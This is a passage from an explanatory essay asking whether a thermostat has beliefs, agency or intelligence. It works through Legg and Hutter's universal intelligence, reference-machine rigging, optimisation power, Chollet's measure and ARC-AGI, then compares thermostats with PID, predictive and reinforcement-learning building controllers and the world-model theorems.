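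In McCarthy's account, the thermostat turns on the heater because it believes that the room is too cold. The theorem instead requires a good regulator always to believe that its goal is satisfied, so at 06:00, when the room is at 17 °C, the thermostat's belief is false. The theorem is about staying within the good set, so it doesn't explain how the thermostat gets a cold room there.

Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer chooses the goal, the boundary and the set $R$, and that other choices would lead to attributing different beliefs to the system. The observer can also choose the environment. A thermostat wired to a cooler can't keep a room warm, but it could if it were wired to a heater, so an observer can treat it as believing that it is wired to a heater.

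The theorem even applies to a doorstop, which has only one state and so one unchanging belief. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as she finds clues and rules out suspects. The thermostat's beliefs change, but only between two ranges of temperature that mostly overlap. Virgo and colleagues leave open how to measure the difference between a trivial interpretation and one that reflects what a system knows.

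## How a thermostat scores on measures of intelligence

An observer can find a goal that fits almost any behaviour, so achieving a goal can't be enough for intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) draws on experts' informal definitions to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turns this definition into a formula that gives every system a number.

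A thermostat also receives a score on this measure, without first having to pass any of the earlier tests of agency. The measure defines an "agent" as anything that chooses actions from a history of inputs, including even a program that prints the digits of $\sqrt{e}$ whatever its inputs are.

### The formula term by term

In each cycle of interaction, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, which could describe a heated room, the environment can send "cold" with a reward of 0, "warm" with a reward of 1, or "hot" with a reward of 0.3.

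The agent receives a reward that indicates how well it is doing. Legg and Hutter decided against building the goal into the agent because that would limit each agent to a single goal. They also couldn't assume that every agent understands instructions, which is the same reason people train dogs with treats.

"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" uses a reward signal to avoid building a goal into each agent. A thermostat's goal is built in. It responds to the observation "cold" but has no input for the reward of 0 that comes with it. A householder can change its goal with the dial, but only to another temperature.

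The formula has three ingredients. The first is the expected total reward that an agent with policy $\pi$ receives in environment $\mu$:

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward in cycle $i$. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so the sum is finite and they don't have to choose how much weight to give early rewards relative to late ones.

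The set $E$ contains all environments that meet this condition and that a computer could simulate. These environments may involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities.

The last ingredient is the weight of each environment, which depends on its Kolmogorov complexity $K(\mu)$. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of $\mu$ on a chosen computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string has no program much shorter than itself. The universal intelligence of $\pi$ is then

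$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that favors simple explanations will do well on average if simple environments count for more.

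Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. An environment can have an elaborate structure and still pay the full reward whatever the agent does.

### A toy calculation

The thermostat's observations are temperatures and its actions are "on" and "off". Its policy depends on the latest temperature and its own previous action, but not on rewards. The formula doesn't include what the signals stand for, so Dennett's water tank and train would count as the same environment as the heated room if "on" and "off" produced the same numbers in each.

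The full sum has infinitely many terms, but four invented environments illustrate how it works. The first is an ordinary heated room that gives a reward for comfortable temperatures. The second is the same room with the heater reversed, the change that Kenton and colleagues used to test for agency. In the other two, the reward does not depend on temperature; one rewards the action "on" and the other rewards "off". A thermostat, a learning program and a switch stuck at "on" receive the following rewards, where 1 is the maximum in each environment.

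| Environment | Program length | Relative weight | Thermostat | Learner | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated room | 10 bits | 2 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Room with reversed heater | 11 bits | 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Reward for "on" | 5 bits | 64 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Reward for "off" | 5 bits | 64 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Share of the maximum score | | | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

For the thermostat, the calculation is

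$$\frac{2(0.95) + 1(0.05) + 64(0.5) + 64(0.5)}{2 + 1 + 64 + 64} = \frac{65.95}{131} \approx 0.50$$

The learner is slightly worse than the thermostat at heating an ordinary room, because it spends some time finding out what each action does. It scores much higher overall because it also learns which actions are rewarded in the other three environments.

A switch that flipped a coin would also earn 0.5 in each of the two simplest environments, which make up 128 of the 131 units of weight, so the thermostat's score of 0.50 doesn't mean that it is half as intelligent as a system could be. Before rounding, the thermostat scores 0.503 and the stuck switch 0.495, a difference of less than a hundredth of the maximum. Perfect control of the heated room would add less than a thousandth of the maximum to the thermostat's score.

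Skill at heating counts for so little because a heated room takes a longer program to describe. The program must specify how fast the room warms and cools and which temperatures earn a reward, while a program that rewards "on" needs hardly any detail. In the toy case, the heated-room program is five bits longer, which reduces the room's weight by a factor of 32.

Counting every house separately wouldn't help the thermostat's score. If all heated rooms share a ten-bit core program, followed by a few more bits for each room's size and insulation, their weights add up to at most the weight of a single ten-bit program.

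### Where specialists rank

Legg and Hutter compared several simple agents. They ranked an agent that acts at random below all others except those that try to do badly. The random agent still gets some reward, since some environments reward it whatever it does, but it misses even the simplest regularities.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also has very low universal intelligence. It does well at chess, but chess has a small weight in the measure and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

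A very basic learner scores higher than Deep Blue. For each observation, it keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action. It picks the action with the best record 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. It would lose to Deep Blue at chess, but it can exploit some regularity in very many environments.

Learners with more memory or foresight score higher still. The basic learner fails when the reward comes from reversing its last action, because its table doesn't include that action. A learner that remembers two cycles can succeed there. But it may still stay at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward in each cycle, even though climbing, which earns nothing at first, would let it earn much more on the way down. Choosing to climb requires a learner that looks two steps ahead.

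AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. It considers every computable environment consistent with its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter weren't sure how high people would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

Like Deep Blue, the thermostat is a specialist. The rules of chess almost certainly take a longer program to describe than a simple heated room does. If they take 20 bits more, the room has about a million times the weight, and holding a temperature would add far more to a system's score than beating the world chess champion. Each machine's total would depend mostly on what it happened to do in simpler environments unrelated to heating or chess.

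Legg and Hutter accept results like this because they wanted to measure general ability. They also judge a system only by what it does. When critics proposed a machine that answers every question from a gigantic table, Legg and Hutter replied that they do not care how a system works inside if it succeeds in enough environments. They gave a similar answer about Searle's Chinese room and about consciousness, which matter to the measure only if they affect performance. A low score for the thermostat therefore leaves open whether it believes or experiences anything.

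### A machine on which the thermostat wins

The formula depends on the reference machine, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Any universal computer can simulate any other using a fixed translating program, so changing machines changes every complexity by at most the length of that program. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and reasonable machines, but acknowledged that it could change how some agents rank and that nobody had found an elegant solution.

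Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any policy a computer could follow, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. There are also reference machines on which a version of AIXI designed for a different machine scores close to the minimum.

Leike and Hutter's proof relies on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. If the agent ever deviates, the environment gives it no further reward. They then construct a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that the environment dominates the sum.

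A simplified version fits into the toy case. Add a fifth environment that pays the full reward to a system that always follows the thermostat's switching rule, and stops paying at the first departure from it. Choose a reference machine on which this environment's program is one bit long and the others keep their lengths. The new environment has a relative weight of 1,024, and the thermostat's score rises to

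$$\frac{65.95 + 1024}{131 + 1024} \approx 0.94$$

Because the learner experiments at the start, it earns almost nothing in the new environment. Its score falls from 0.95 to about 0.11, although neither device has changed.

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural choices, but ruling them out requires a definition of a natural machine, which is hard to give. One proposal is to accept only machines that can simulate some standard machine, and that the standard machine can simulate, with short translating programs. This only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to find the natural machines by working out how easily each one simulates the others, but the probability distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

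Requiring short translating programs would also be a weak safeguard against rigging in the thermostat's case. Leike and Hutter calculate that the rigged machine needs only about ten extra bits to simulate the ordinary one when the margin is a thousandth. The program that lets the ordinary machine simulate the rigged one has to include the favoured policy. The thermostat's policy is only three lines long, so that program would be among the shortest for any machine rigged in this way.

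The measure's dependence on the choice of machine can also be useful. Alexander and Hutter (2021) point out in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* that a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs would give a measure of chess intelligence. One could measure skill at heating in the same way. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) mentions another method, which is to keep the formula but sum over a smaller set of environments. A thermostat would score very well on a sum over heated rooms, but such a measure would have little to do with general intelligence.

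### Punishing the thermostat for success

Legg and Hutter use an example to distinguish intelligence from success. A questioner lays twenty \$10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn, handing over the note after a "yes" and keeping it after a "no". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is saying "yes" every time, but the questioner now shoots anyone who says it. A very dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive by luck.

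Like the dim player, a thermostat in a heated room succeeds without responding to reward. It would act the same way if comfort earned no reward. Alexander and Hutter found a way to remove this kind of success from the score.

They allow rewards from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward. Every environment $\mu$ then has a mirror image $\bar\mu$, which sends the same observations but reverses the sign of every reward. They require a reference machine on which $\mu$ and $\bar\mu$ always have the same complexity. One can build such a machine by taking an ordinary one and making every program start with a keyword that specifies whether to reverse the rewards.

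Suppose that an agent ignores rewards. It acts in the same way in $\mu$ and in $\bar\mu$, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other:

$$V_{\bar\mu}^{\pi} = -V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The two environments have equal weight and cancel out. Since this is true of every pair, the agent's universal intelligence is exactly 0.

Alexander and Hutter illustrate this with an agent that repeats one action forever. They don't discuss thermostats, but the proof covers any policy that ignores rewards. A thermostat, a timer and a switch stuck at "on" therefore score 0, as does a chess program that has no input for rewards, however well it plays.

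The thermostat scored 0.5 in the toy environment that rewards "on", but it loses 0.5 in the mirror image, for a total of zero. The learner scored 0.95 in the original. If it makes equally few mistakes in the mirror image, where "on" is penalized, it loses only 0.05 there, for a total of 0.9.

This change also protects the thermostat's score from a rigged reference machine. Any environment that rewards following the switching rule has an equally weighted mirror image that punishes it by the same amount, so the two cancel out. Alexander and Hutter offer symmetry as one answer to Leike and Hutter's question of what other properties a good reference machine should have. The answer is only partial, because the choice of symmetric machine can still affect how learners compare with one another.

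One might object that a thermostat doesn't keep a room comfortable by luck. An engineer chose its switching rule because people like warm rooms, and a world where people prefer to freeze is less likely. The symmetric measure is designed to exclude this knowledge, which is reasonable for measuring how well a system can discover which actions are rewarded but makes the measure useless for choosing between two thermostats.

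A system that reliably did the opposite of what brings reward would have a negative score. Alexander and Hutter suggest that one might ignore the minus sign, since a student who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test must know the right answers. They regard the measure as valid with or without the sign, and the thermostat scores 0 either way.

### Estimating the score

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by sampling. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so simpler environments automatically get more weight. An agent's score was its average reward over the sample.

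In this test, the first bit of each program determined whether its rewards were reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero. Each program was often run twice, once with each value of the bit. A thermostat connected to the test would do as well as chance, because the bit changes only the rewards, which a thermostat ignores.

Legg and Veness tested learning programs, using 10,000 sampled environments for most of them. The simplest, Freq, tracks the average reward for each action and ignores observations. Three versions of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each situation, scored higher than Freq, and a practical approximation to AIXI scored higher still. Legg and Veness had expected this order, and it held when the agents had 100,000 cycles in each environment. With fewer cycles, the approximation to AIXI lost its lead because it learns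 slowly.

Freq responds to rewards and ignores observations, which is nearly the opposite of what a thermostat does. It would be hopeless at keeping a room warm, since it would soon settle on whichever of "on" and "off" had brought more reward on average. Yet it scored above zero, as it would in the toy case, where two simple environments reward a single action.

The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the machine's tape or swapped the order of reward and observation. This is some evidence that an ordinary machine gives sensible results, but they tried only one machine and minor variants of it. They also suggested that a more complicated machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that environments resembling the real world would have shorter programs. Heated rooms would count for more on such a machine.

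### Bits of optimisation

Some people think of intelligence as closer to the power to bring about unlikely results, and a thermostat has some of that power. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a way to measure it in *Measuring Optimization Power*. His method ranks all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, then finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one the system achieved. The optimisation power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction.

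Suppose that an uncontrolled room is equally likely to be at any temperature within a range of 32 degrees. A thermostat keeps it within a band of 2 degrees, from 19 to 21 °C, and has no preference among the temperatures inside the band. Its optimisation power is

$$\log_2 \frac{32}{2} = 4 \text{ bits}$$

So there was one chance in 16 that the room would have been as comfortable without it.

The figure depends on how finely the preferences distinguish between temperatures. Suppose instead that the thermostat always prefers temperatures closer to 20 °C. When the room is $d$ degrees away, the temperatures at least as good span $2d$ degrees, and the optimisation power is $\log_2(16/d)$. This gives 4 bits at 21 °C and 5 bits at 20.5 °C, but no finite number when the room passes through exactly 20 °C, although the thermostat does nothing at that moment.

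The figure also depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, includes this in the definition by using a default probability for each outcome. In a well-insulated house that would be between 19 and 21 °C half the time anyway, the same thermostat achieves 1 bit. One reader of the review objected that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a measure like this may reflect the surroundings more than the agent. The reader also thought that most of the problem was finding the right default.

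Another objection in the same discussion is that someone who understood a system completely would never be surprised by its results, and so could never call anything an optimiser. Another reader replied that the measure depends on how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present. For example, an engineer who knows the thermostat's switching rule can still calculate how often an unheated room would be at 20 °C.

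Longer periods produce higher scores. If the temperature of an uncontrolled room in each hour were independent of the hour before, a thermostat that kept the room in the band for 24 hours would score $24 \times 4 = 96$ bits. Real rooms change temperature slowly, so the true figure is lower, but a thermostat could still accumulate a large total over a winter by repeating one simple operation.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, and he told a reader that he didn't directly equate it with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. On his definition, the thermostat's bits count for little because they all come from one domain. But to compare systems across domains, someone has to decide which domains matter and how much, as Legg and Hutter did with their weights.

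The measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so it treats a room slightly outside the comfortable band like any other second-best result, even if the best result is barely better. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers ways to include how much better one outcome is than another. Adding a terrible outcome that never happens can distort one of these, and the paper ends without a satisfactory replacement.

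### Acquiring a skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can raise that skill as much as they like by supplying built-in knowledge or unlimited practice.

He separates the intelligent system from what it produces, which he calls a skill program. When a neural network trains on a video game, the training process together with the network is the intelligent system, and the finished network is the skill program. Chollet counts only the first as intelligent. For a system $IS$ and a chosen scope of tasks $T$, his measure is

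$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

The score $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it. Each $C$ is a course of training that leads the system to that level, and $P_C$ is its probability. In the fraction, $P$ is the share of the solution already built into the system, and $E$ is the relevant new information it receives during training. $GD$, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that can't be obtained from the system's starting state and the shortest program that does best in training.

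Suppose two learners have the same built-in knowledge, so that $P$ is 0.2 for both, and $GD$ is 0.5 for both. One needs an experience of 0.3 to solve the task and the other needs 0.8. Their fractions are $0.5/0.5 = 1$ and $0.5/1.0 = 0.5$. The learner that needed less experience scores twice as high, even though both end up equally skilled.

A thermostat leaves the factory with the whole solution to the task of heating a room. $P$ is therefore 1, $E$ is 0, and nothing remains to generalise, so the fraction is $0/1 = 0$. No training can bring the thermostat to the required level on any other task, such as heating a room with a reversed heater, so the sum has no terms. The thermostat's intelligence is 0 whatever tasks the evaluator chooses and however much she values them.

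Choosing a suitable reference machine can raise a thermostat's score on Legg and Hutter's original formula for universal intelligence, but no choice of tasks can raise its score on Chollet's measure. On his account, the thermostat is a skill program, and the credit for it belongs to the engineer.

Newer thermostats that learn when people are at home would score a little above 0. They learn those times themselves, but their designers supplied nearly everything else, including the idea of a daily schedule.

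Legg and Hutter had rejected definitions of intelligence that include efficiency. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than the person. This objection concerns computing resources, while Chollet measures how much information a system needs. Legg and Hutter noted that their own measure partly accounts for this need, since an agent that learns quickly starts earning rewards sooner. The two measures differ more seriously in how they treat built-in competence. A machine built with the right response to every simple environment would have very high universal intelligence but no intelligence by Chollet's measure.

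Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet about whether one scale can fit every system. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, all problem-solving methods do equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally. Learning would then give no advantage over a thermostat's fixed rule. Legg and Hutter argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because it gives simple environments more weight. Chollet concludes from the theorem that any intelligence is suited to some range of problems and not to others.

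François Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but can't survive on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding short routes between points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding long ones, and they can pack shapes in two or three dimensions but not in four. He therefore thinks AI tests should use tasks that matter to people and start from the knowledge people are born with.

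Chollet did not claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that acquiring skills efficiently covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. The thermostat lacks this sign, which is evidence against its being intelligent but does not prove that it has no intelligence at all.

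### The measures in 2025 and 2026

Chollet's definition has led to ARC-AGI, a series of tests with puzzles that people find easy and that a system can't solve by memorising answers. In the early versions, a system sees a few examples of how one grid of coloured squares turns into another and has to work out the rule. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which used the second version, solved 24 per cent of a private set of puzzles, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of general intelligence.

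The percentage of puzzles solved measures skill, but Chollet's definition of intelligence also requires a measure of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) surveys work on these tests and finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

The third version includes efficiency in the score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes unfamiliar environments in which a system has to act. The test counts the actions the system needs to solve each environment and compares this with the number people need. A system beats the test if it matches or exceeds human efficiency on average across a private set of environments. This is closer to Legg and Hutter's cycle of actions and observations than the grid puzzles were, but the standard is human performance instead of a mathematical maximum.

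Counting actions doesn't measure what a system already had built in, which is part of Chollet's formula. Keeping the environments private addresses this indirectly, since developers can't build in solutions to environments they haven't seen. A thermostat works only because its designers knew the task in advance.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that a system can outperform an educated adult on tasks that require a lot of knowledge and still do very badly on the new problems in ARC-AGI. It also warns that tests like ARC-AGI may define intelligence too narrowly, by measuring an aptitude for one class of puzzle. Such a test could underrate a system that learns quickly in other ways, but not a thermostat, which would learn nothing from any class of puzzle.

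## What could separate a thermostat from a narrow AI system

Deep Blue and a household thermostat both do badly on measures of general intelligence, because each does only one job. Yet most people would call Deep Blue, but not the thermostat, an AI system. If there is a good reason for this distinction, Deep Blue and other narrow AI systems should share some feature that the thermostat lacks. One way to look for it is to compare machines of increasing sophistication and check which ones have each proposed feature.

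### From a metal strip to an image classifier

A bimetallic thermostat has only two settings, so the room's temperature keeps swinging. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) simulated a room controlled with a 1 °C dead band. The temperature swung by about 1.7 °C because the room responds to the switch a few minutes late.

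A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller can set the heater anywhere between off and full. If $e$ is the set point minus the room's temperature, the controller's output is

$$u = K_p\left(e + \frac{1}{T_i}\int e\,dt + T_d\,\frac{de}{dt}\right)$$

The first term is proportional to the present error. Used alone, it leaves a small error, as it did in Pearson's cruise control. When the outdoor temperature fell by 3 °C in the simulation, a proportional controller let the room settle a third of a degree below the set point. The integral term adds up past errors and keeps growing until the error is gone. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which reduces overshoot. Engineers usually leave it out of building controls because buildings respond too slowly for it to help much.

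The integral stores more than the thermostat's one bit, but it can make the room overheat. If someone shuts down the heating overnight and leaves the controller running, the integral grows for hours without affecting the room. In another simulation by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, the heating stayed on full after it restarted, and the room overshot its set point by more than 6 °C.

The next machine plans ahead using a model of the building, a method called model predictive control. The simplest model is one equation:

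$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{\text{out}} - T}{R} + Q$$

Here $C$ is the heat needed to warm the building by one degree, $R$ is how well the walls resist heat loss, and $Q$ is the heat from the heater, the sun and the people inside. The controller uses the model to predict the results of many sequences of heater settings. It picks the best sequence, carries out the first step, takes a new reading and plans again.

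Suppose electricity becomes more expensive at 07:00 and nobody gets up before then. With the warming and cooling rates used earlier, a planning controller would start the heater at about 06:13 so that the room reached 21 °C at 07:00. The room would then stay above 19 °C until 07:40 without any heating. With the thermostat, the room would need heating at the higher price from 07:20.

A thermostat that learns a household's habits can be much simpler than this. It could use a motion detector to count how often someone is at home in each half-hour of the week, and lower the set point when the count is small.

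A traditional chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores the resulting positions with a formula. It picks its move as if the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the engine, a method called minimax. If one move leads to a score of 3 or −2, depending on the reply, and another leads to 1 or 0, the engine chooses the second because its worst score is 0 rather than −2.

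An image classifier turns the numbers that encode a photograph into a score for each possible label. It multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using millions of weights. A training program has adjusted the weights to reduce the classifier's errors on photographs that people had labelled. In a frozen classifier, the weights no longer change.

### Cooling by reinforcement learning

Some narrow AI systems do the same job as a thermostat. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one that DeepMind and Google tested with Trane, a building controls supplier. It ran the plants that chill water for a university campus and for a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

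Rules written by engineers normally decide which machines in such a plant run and what set point each one gets. A simple feedback controller then holds each set point. The learning system took over the choice of set points and left the controllers below it in place. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings as follows:

1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that the plant's managers allowed.
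2. A group of neural networks predicted how much energy each combination would use, and whether it would push any of 24 quantities, such as a water temperature, past its limit.
3. The system discarded the combinations that seemed likely to break a limit.
4. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty where the networks disagreed. Occasionally it tried one that they disagreed about, in order to learn more.

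The networks retrained daily on the latest data. For three months at each site, the learning system and the engineers' rules ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar weather and demand, and found energy savings of about 9 per cent at the university and 13 per cent at the other site. In some conditions the system ran the cooling towers harder than the engineers' rules did, which used more power in the towers but saved more in the chillers.

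Their early networks often made no use of the settings. The engineers' rules had nearly always produced the same ones, so a network trained on the old records could predict energy use from the weather and demand alone. Its predictions looked accurate but were no help in choosing between settings. The team therefore tested whether the predictions changed sensibly when the settings changed, and preferred data from the days when the learning system had been in control.

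*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses these trials as its evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling. It excludes Google's better-known data-centre work because no public primary source confirms that the controller used reinforcement learning. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics said Google's claimed 40 per cent reduction in cooling energy lacked peer review and reproducibility. It also cites a 2025 report of 14 to 21 per cent savings in a working data centre, from a system that learned from stored records. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from real installations still lags behind the algorithms.

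Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, compared a learning controller with a planning controller in an occupied house in Indiana. Each ran the heating for a month by adjusting the thermostat's set point.

| Controller | Energy saved compared with a constant set point | 95% confidence interval | Complaints of discomfort |
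|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with a fixed model | 18.1% | 4.4 to 30.9% | none |
| Reinforcement learning | 20.9% | 2.6 to 38.3% | three |

The intervals overlap so much that the experiment doesn't show which controller saves more. The learning controller also kept the house cooler, which may account for part of its saving. Its clearer advantage was in labour. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing it in another house would take about six days instead of nine.

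### Where each dividing line falls

Breadth is one proposed feature that doesn't separate the thermostat from the other machines in the series, because a narrow AI system does one kind of task by definition. The cooling system used the same algorithm at both sites, but it needed data from each plant and a list of limits that engineers had worked out with the managers.

The other possible difference is the source of the goal. People chose the thermostat's set point, the cooling system's target of low energy use, the chess engine's aim of winning and the classifier's labels. The closest to an exception is the learning controller in Indiana, which learned its reward function with little guidance from users. But it learned from records of the house's past operation, and heating the house was still the occupants' purpose.

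The remaining features divide the series, but in different places. The last column shows whether each machine has a target and feedback about it, as a thermostat does.

| System | Learns in use | Predicts the effects of its actions | Plans | Has a target and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bimetallic thermostat | no | no | no | yes |
| PID controller | no | no | no | yes |
| Planning controller with a fixed model | no | yes | yes | yes |
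| Habit-learning thermostat | yes | no | no | yes |
| Luo and colleagues' cooling system | yes | yes | one decision at a time | yes |
| Chess engine | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Frozen image classifier | no | no | no | no |

Complexity is missing from the table because it has no natural threshold. It would also rank a classifier that has millions of weights but can't plan above the simplest planning controller, whose model needs only two constants, $R$ and $C$. Complexity may still matter for what it makes possible, as it does in Bennett's unity condition, but then we should look for that ability directly.

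If the test is whether a system learns while in use, the chess engine and the frozen classifier are grouped with the ordinary thermostat, while the habit-learning thermostat, with its simple table of counts, is not. The cooling system would join the ordinary thermostat as soon as someone turned off its daily training, even though its next decision would be the same. Kenton and colleagues' test of agency also excludes most frozen policies. Dretske asked instead whether a system has ever learned. The frozen classifier passes that test, but a chess engine whose programmers wrote every rule still fails.

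The frozen classifier lacks even the feedback that a thermostat has. When it labels a photograph "panda", the label doesn't affect the next photograph, and nothing measures whether the label was right. The classifier is more like a thermometer, which measures the temperature but doesn't change it. During training, each error led to a change in the weights that made similar errors less likely, but that feedback ended with training. Someone could create a new feedback loop by connecting the classifier to a machine that acts on its labels and changes what the camera records next.

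Prediction and planning are more promising dividing lines, because a thermostat clearly lacks these abilities. The habit-learning thermostat does predict when people will be at home, but not what the heater will do to the room. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) similarly lists the ordinary thermostat as having no model of its own, because the relevant physics is "implicit in design". But the classifier also lacks both abilities, so neither separates the thermostat from narrow AI systems in general.

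### Agents that must contain a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that agents with certain abilities must contain a world model, which they define as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They consider agents that can accept many goals, each a sequence of sub-goals. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

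Suppose that for every goal of depth up to $n$, an agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $p$ be the true probability that an action has a certain result. Then someone who knows only the agent's policy can work out an estimate $\hat p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose turning on a heater warms a cold room 70 per cent of the time. We ask the agent to try it ten times, letting the room cool in between, and to commit at the start to either the goal that the heater works at most $r$ times or the goal that it works more than $r$ times. The chance that it works at most 6 times is 0.35, and the chance that it works at most 7 times is 0.62. A perfect agent will therefore choose "more than" when $r$ is 6 and "at most" when $r$ is 7. By finding where its choice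 changes, we can learn that the heater works about 7 times in 10 without looking inside the agent.

The result is different for agents whose goals concern only the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at these goals even when nothing definite about the probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

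The theorem doesn't draw a sharp line here, although this looks like a difference in kind. The model it guarantees gets gradually better as the agent becomes able to pursue longer goals. With $p = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the maximum error at a depth of 2 is 0.68, which is almost uninformative because any guess between 0 and 1 is within 0.7 of the truth. The maximum error falls to 0.22 at a depth of 11 and 0.07 at a depth of 101.

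The theorem also requires that the environment have a finite number of states, that every state be reachable from every other, and that the probabilities not change over time. Real plants often break the last condition. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, dirt made the chillers less efficient and sensors drifted. The original theorem also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though agents that act at random must have a failure rate below one half.

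Requiring competence at every goal is a more serious limitation, because real systems are good at some things and bad at others. In a small test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues could still recover a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that where an agent isn't competent, its policy can fit a model that differs from the real environment, so we can't tell from the policy which model is right.

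None of the machines in the series meets the theorem's conditions. A thermostat accepts different temperatures as goals, but it cannot take an instruction to reach 22 °C, then 18 °C, and then heat only the study. The chess engine can plan many moves ahead, but only to win at chess. It has a model of the game because programmers gave it the rules, and the planning controller has a model of the building because engineers supplied one. The theorem is therefore more useful for distinguishing narrow agents from general ones than for distinguishing thermostats from narrow AI.

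Even for general agents, the theorem shows only that the policy contains information about the environment, not that the agent uses this information to plan. A gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorem.

### Why prediction might be a difference in kind

A difference in kind is easier to argue for by looking inside the machines. Before acting, a planning controller can work out what would happen if the heater came on at 06:00 or stayed off until 06:13. A thermostat has nothing inside it that corresponds to an action it doesn't take. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* uses this contrast to separate thermostats from animals and learning systems, on the grounds that a thermostat merely reacts and can't evaluate alternatives. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*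 (2025) likewise reserves agency for deliberation that uses a model.

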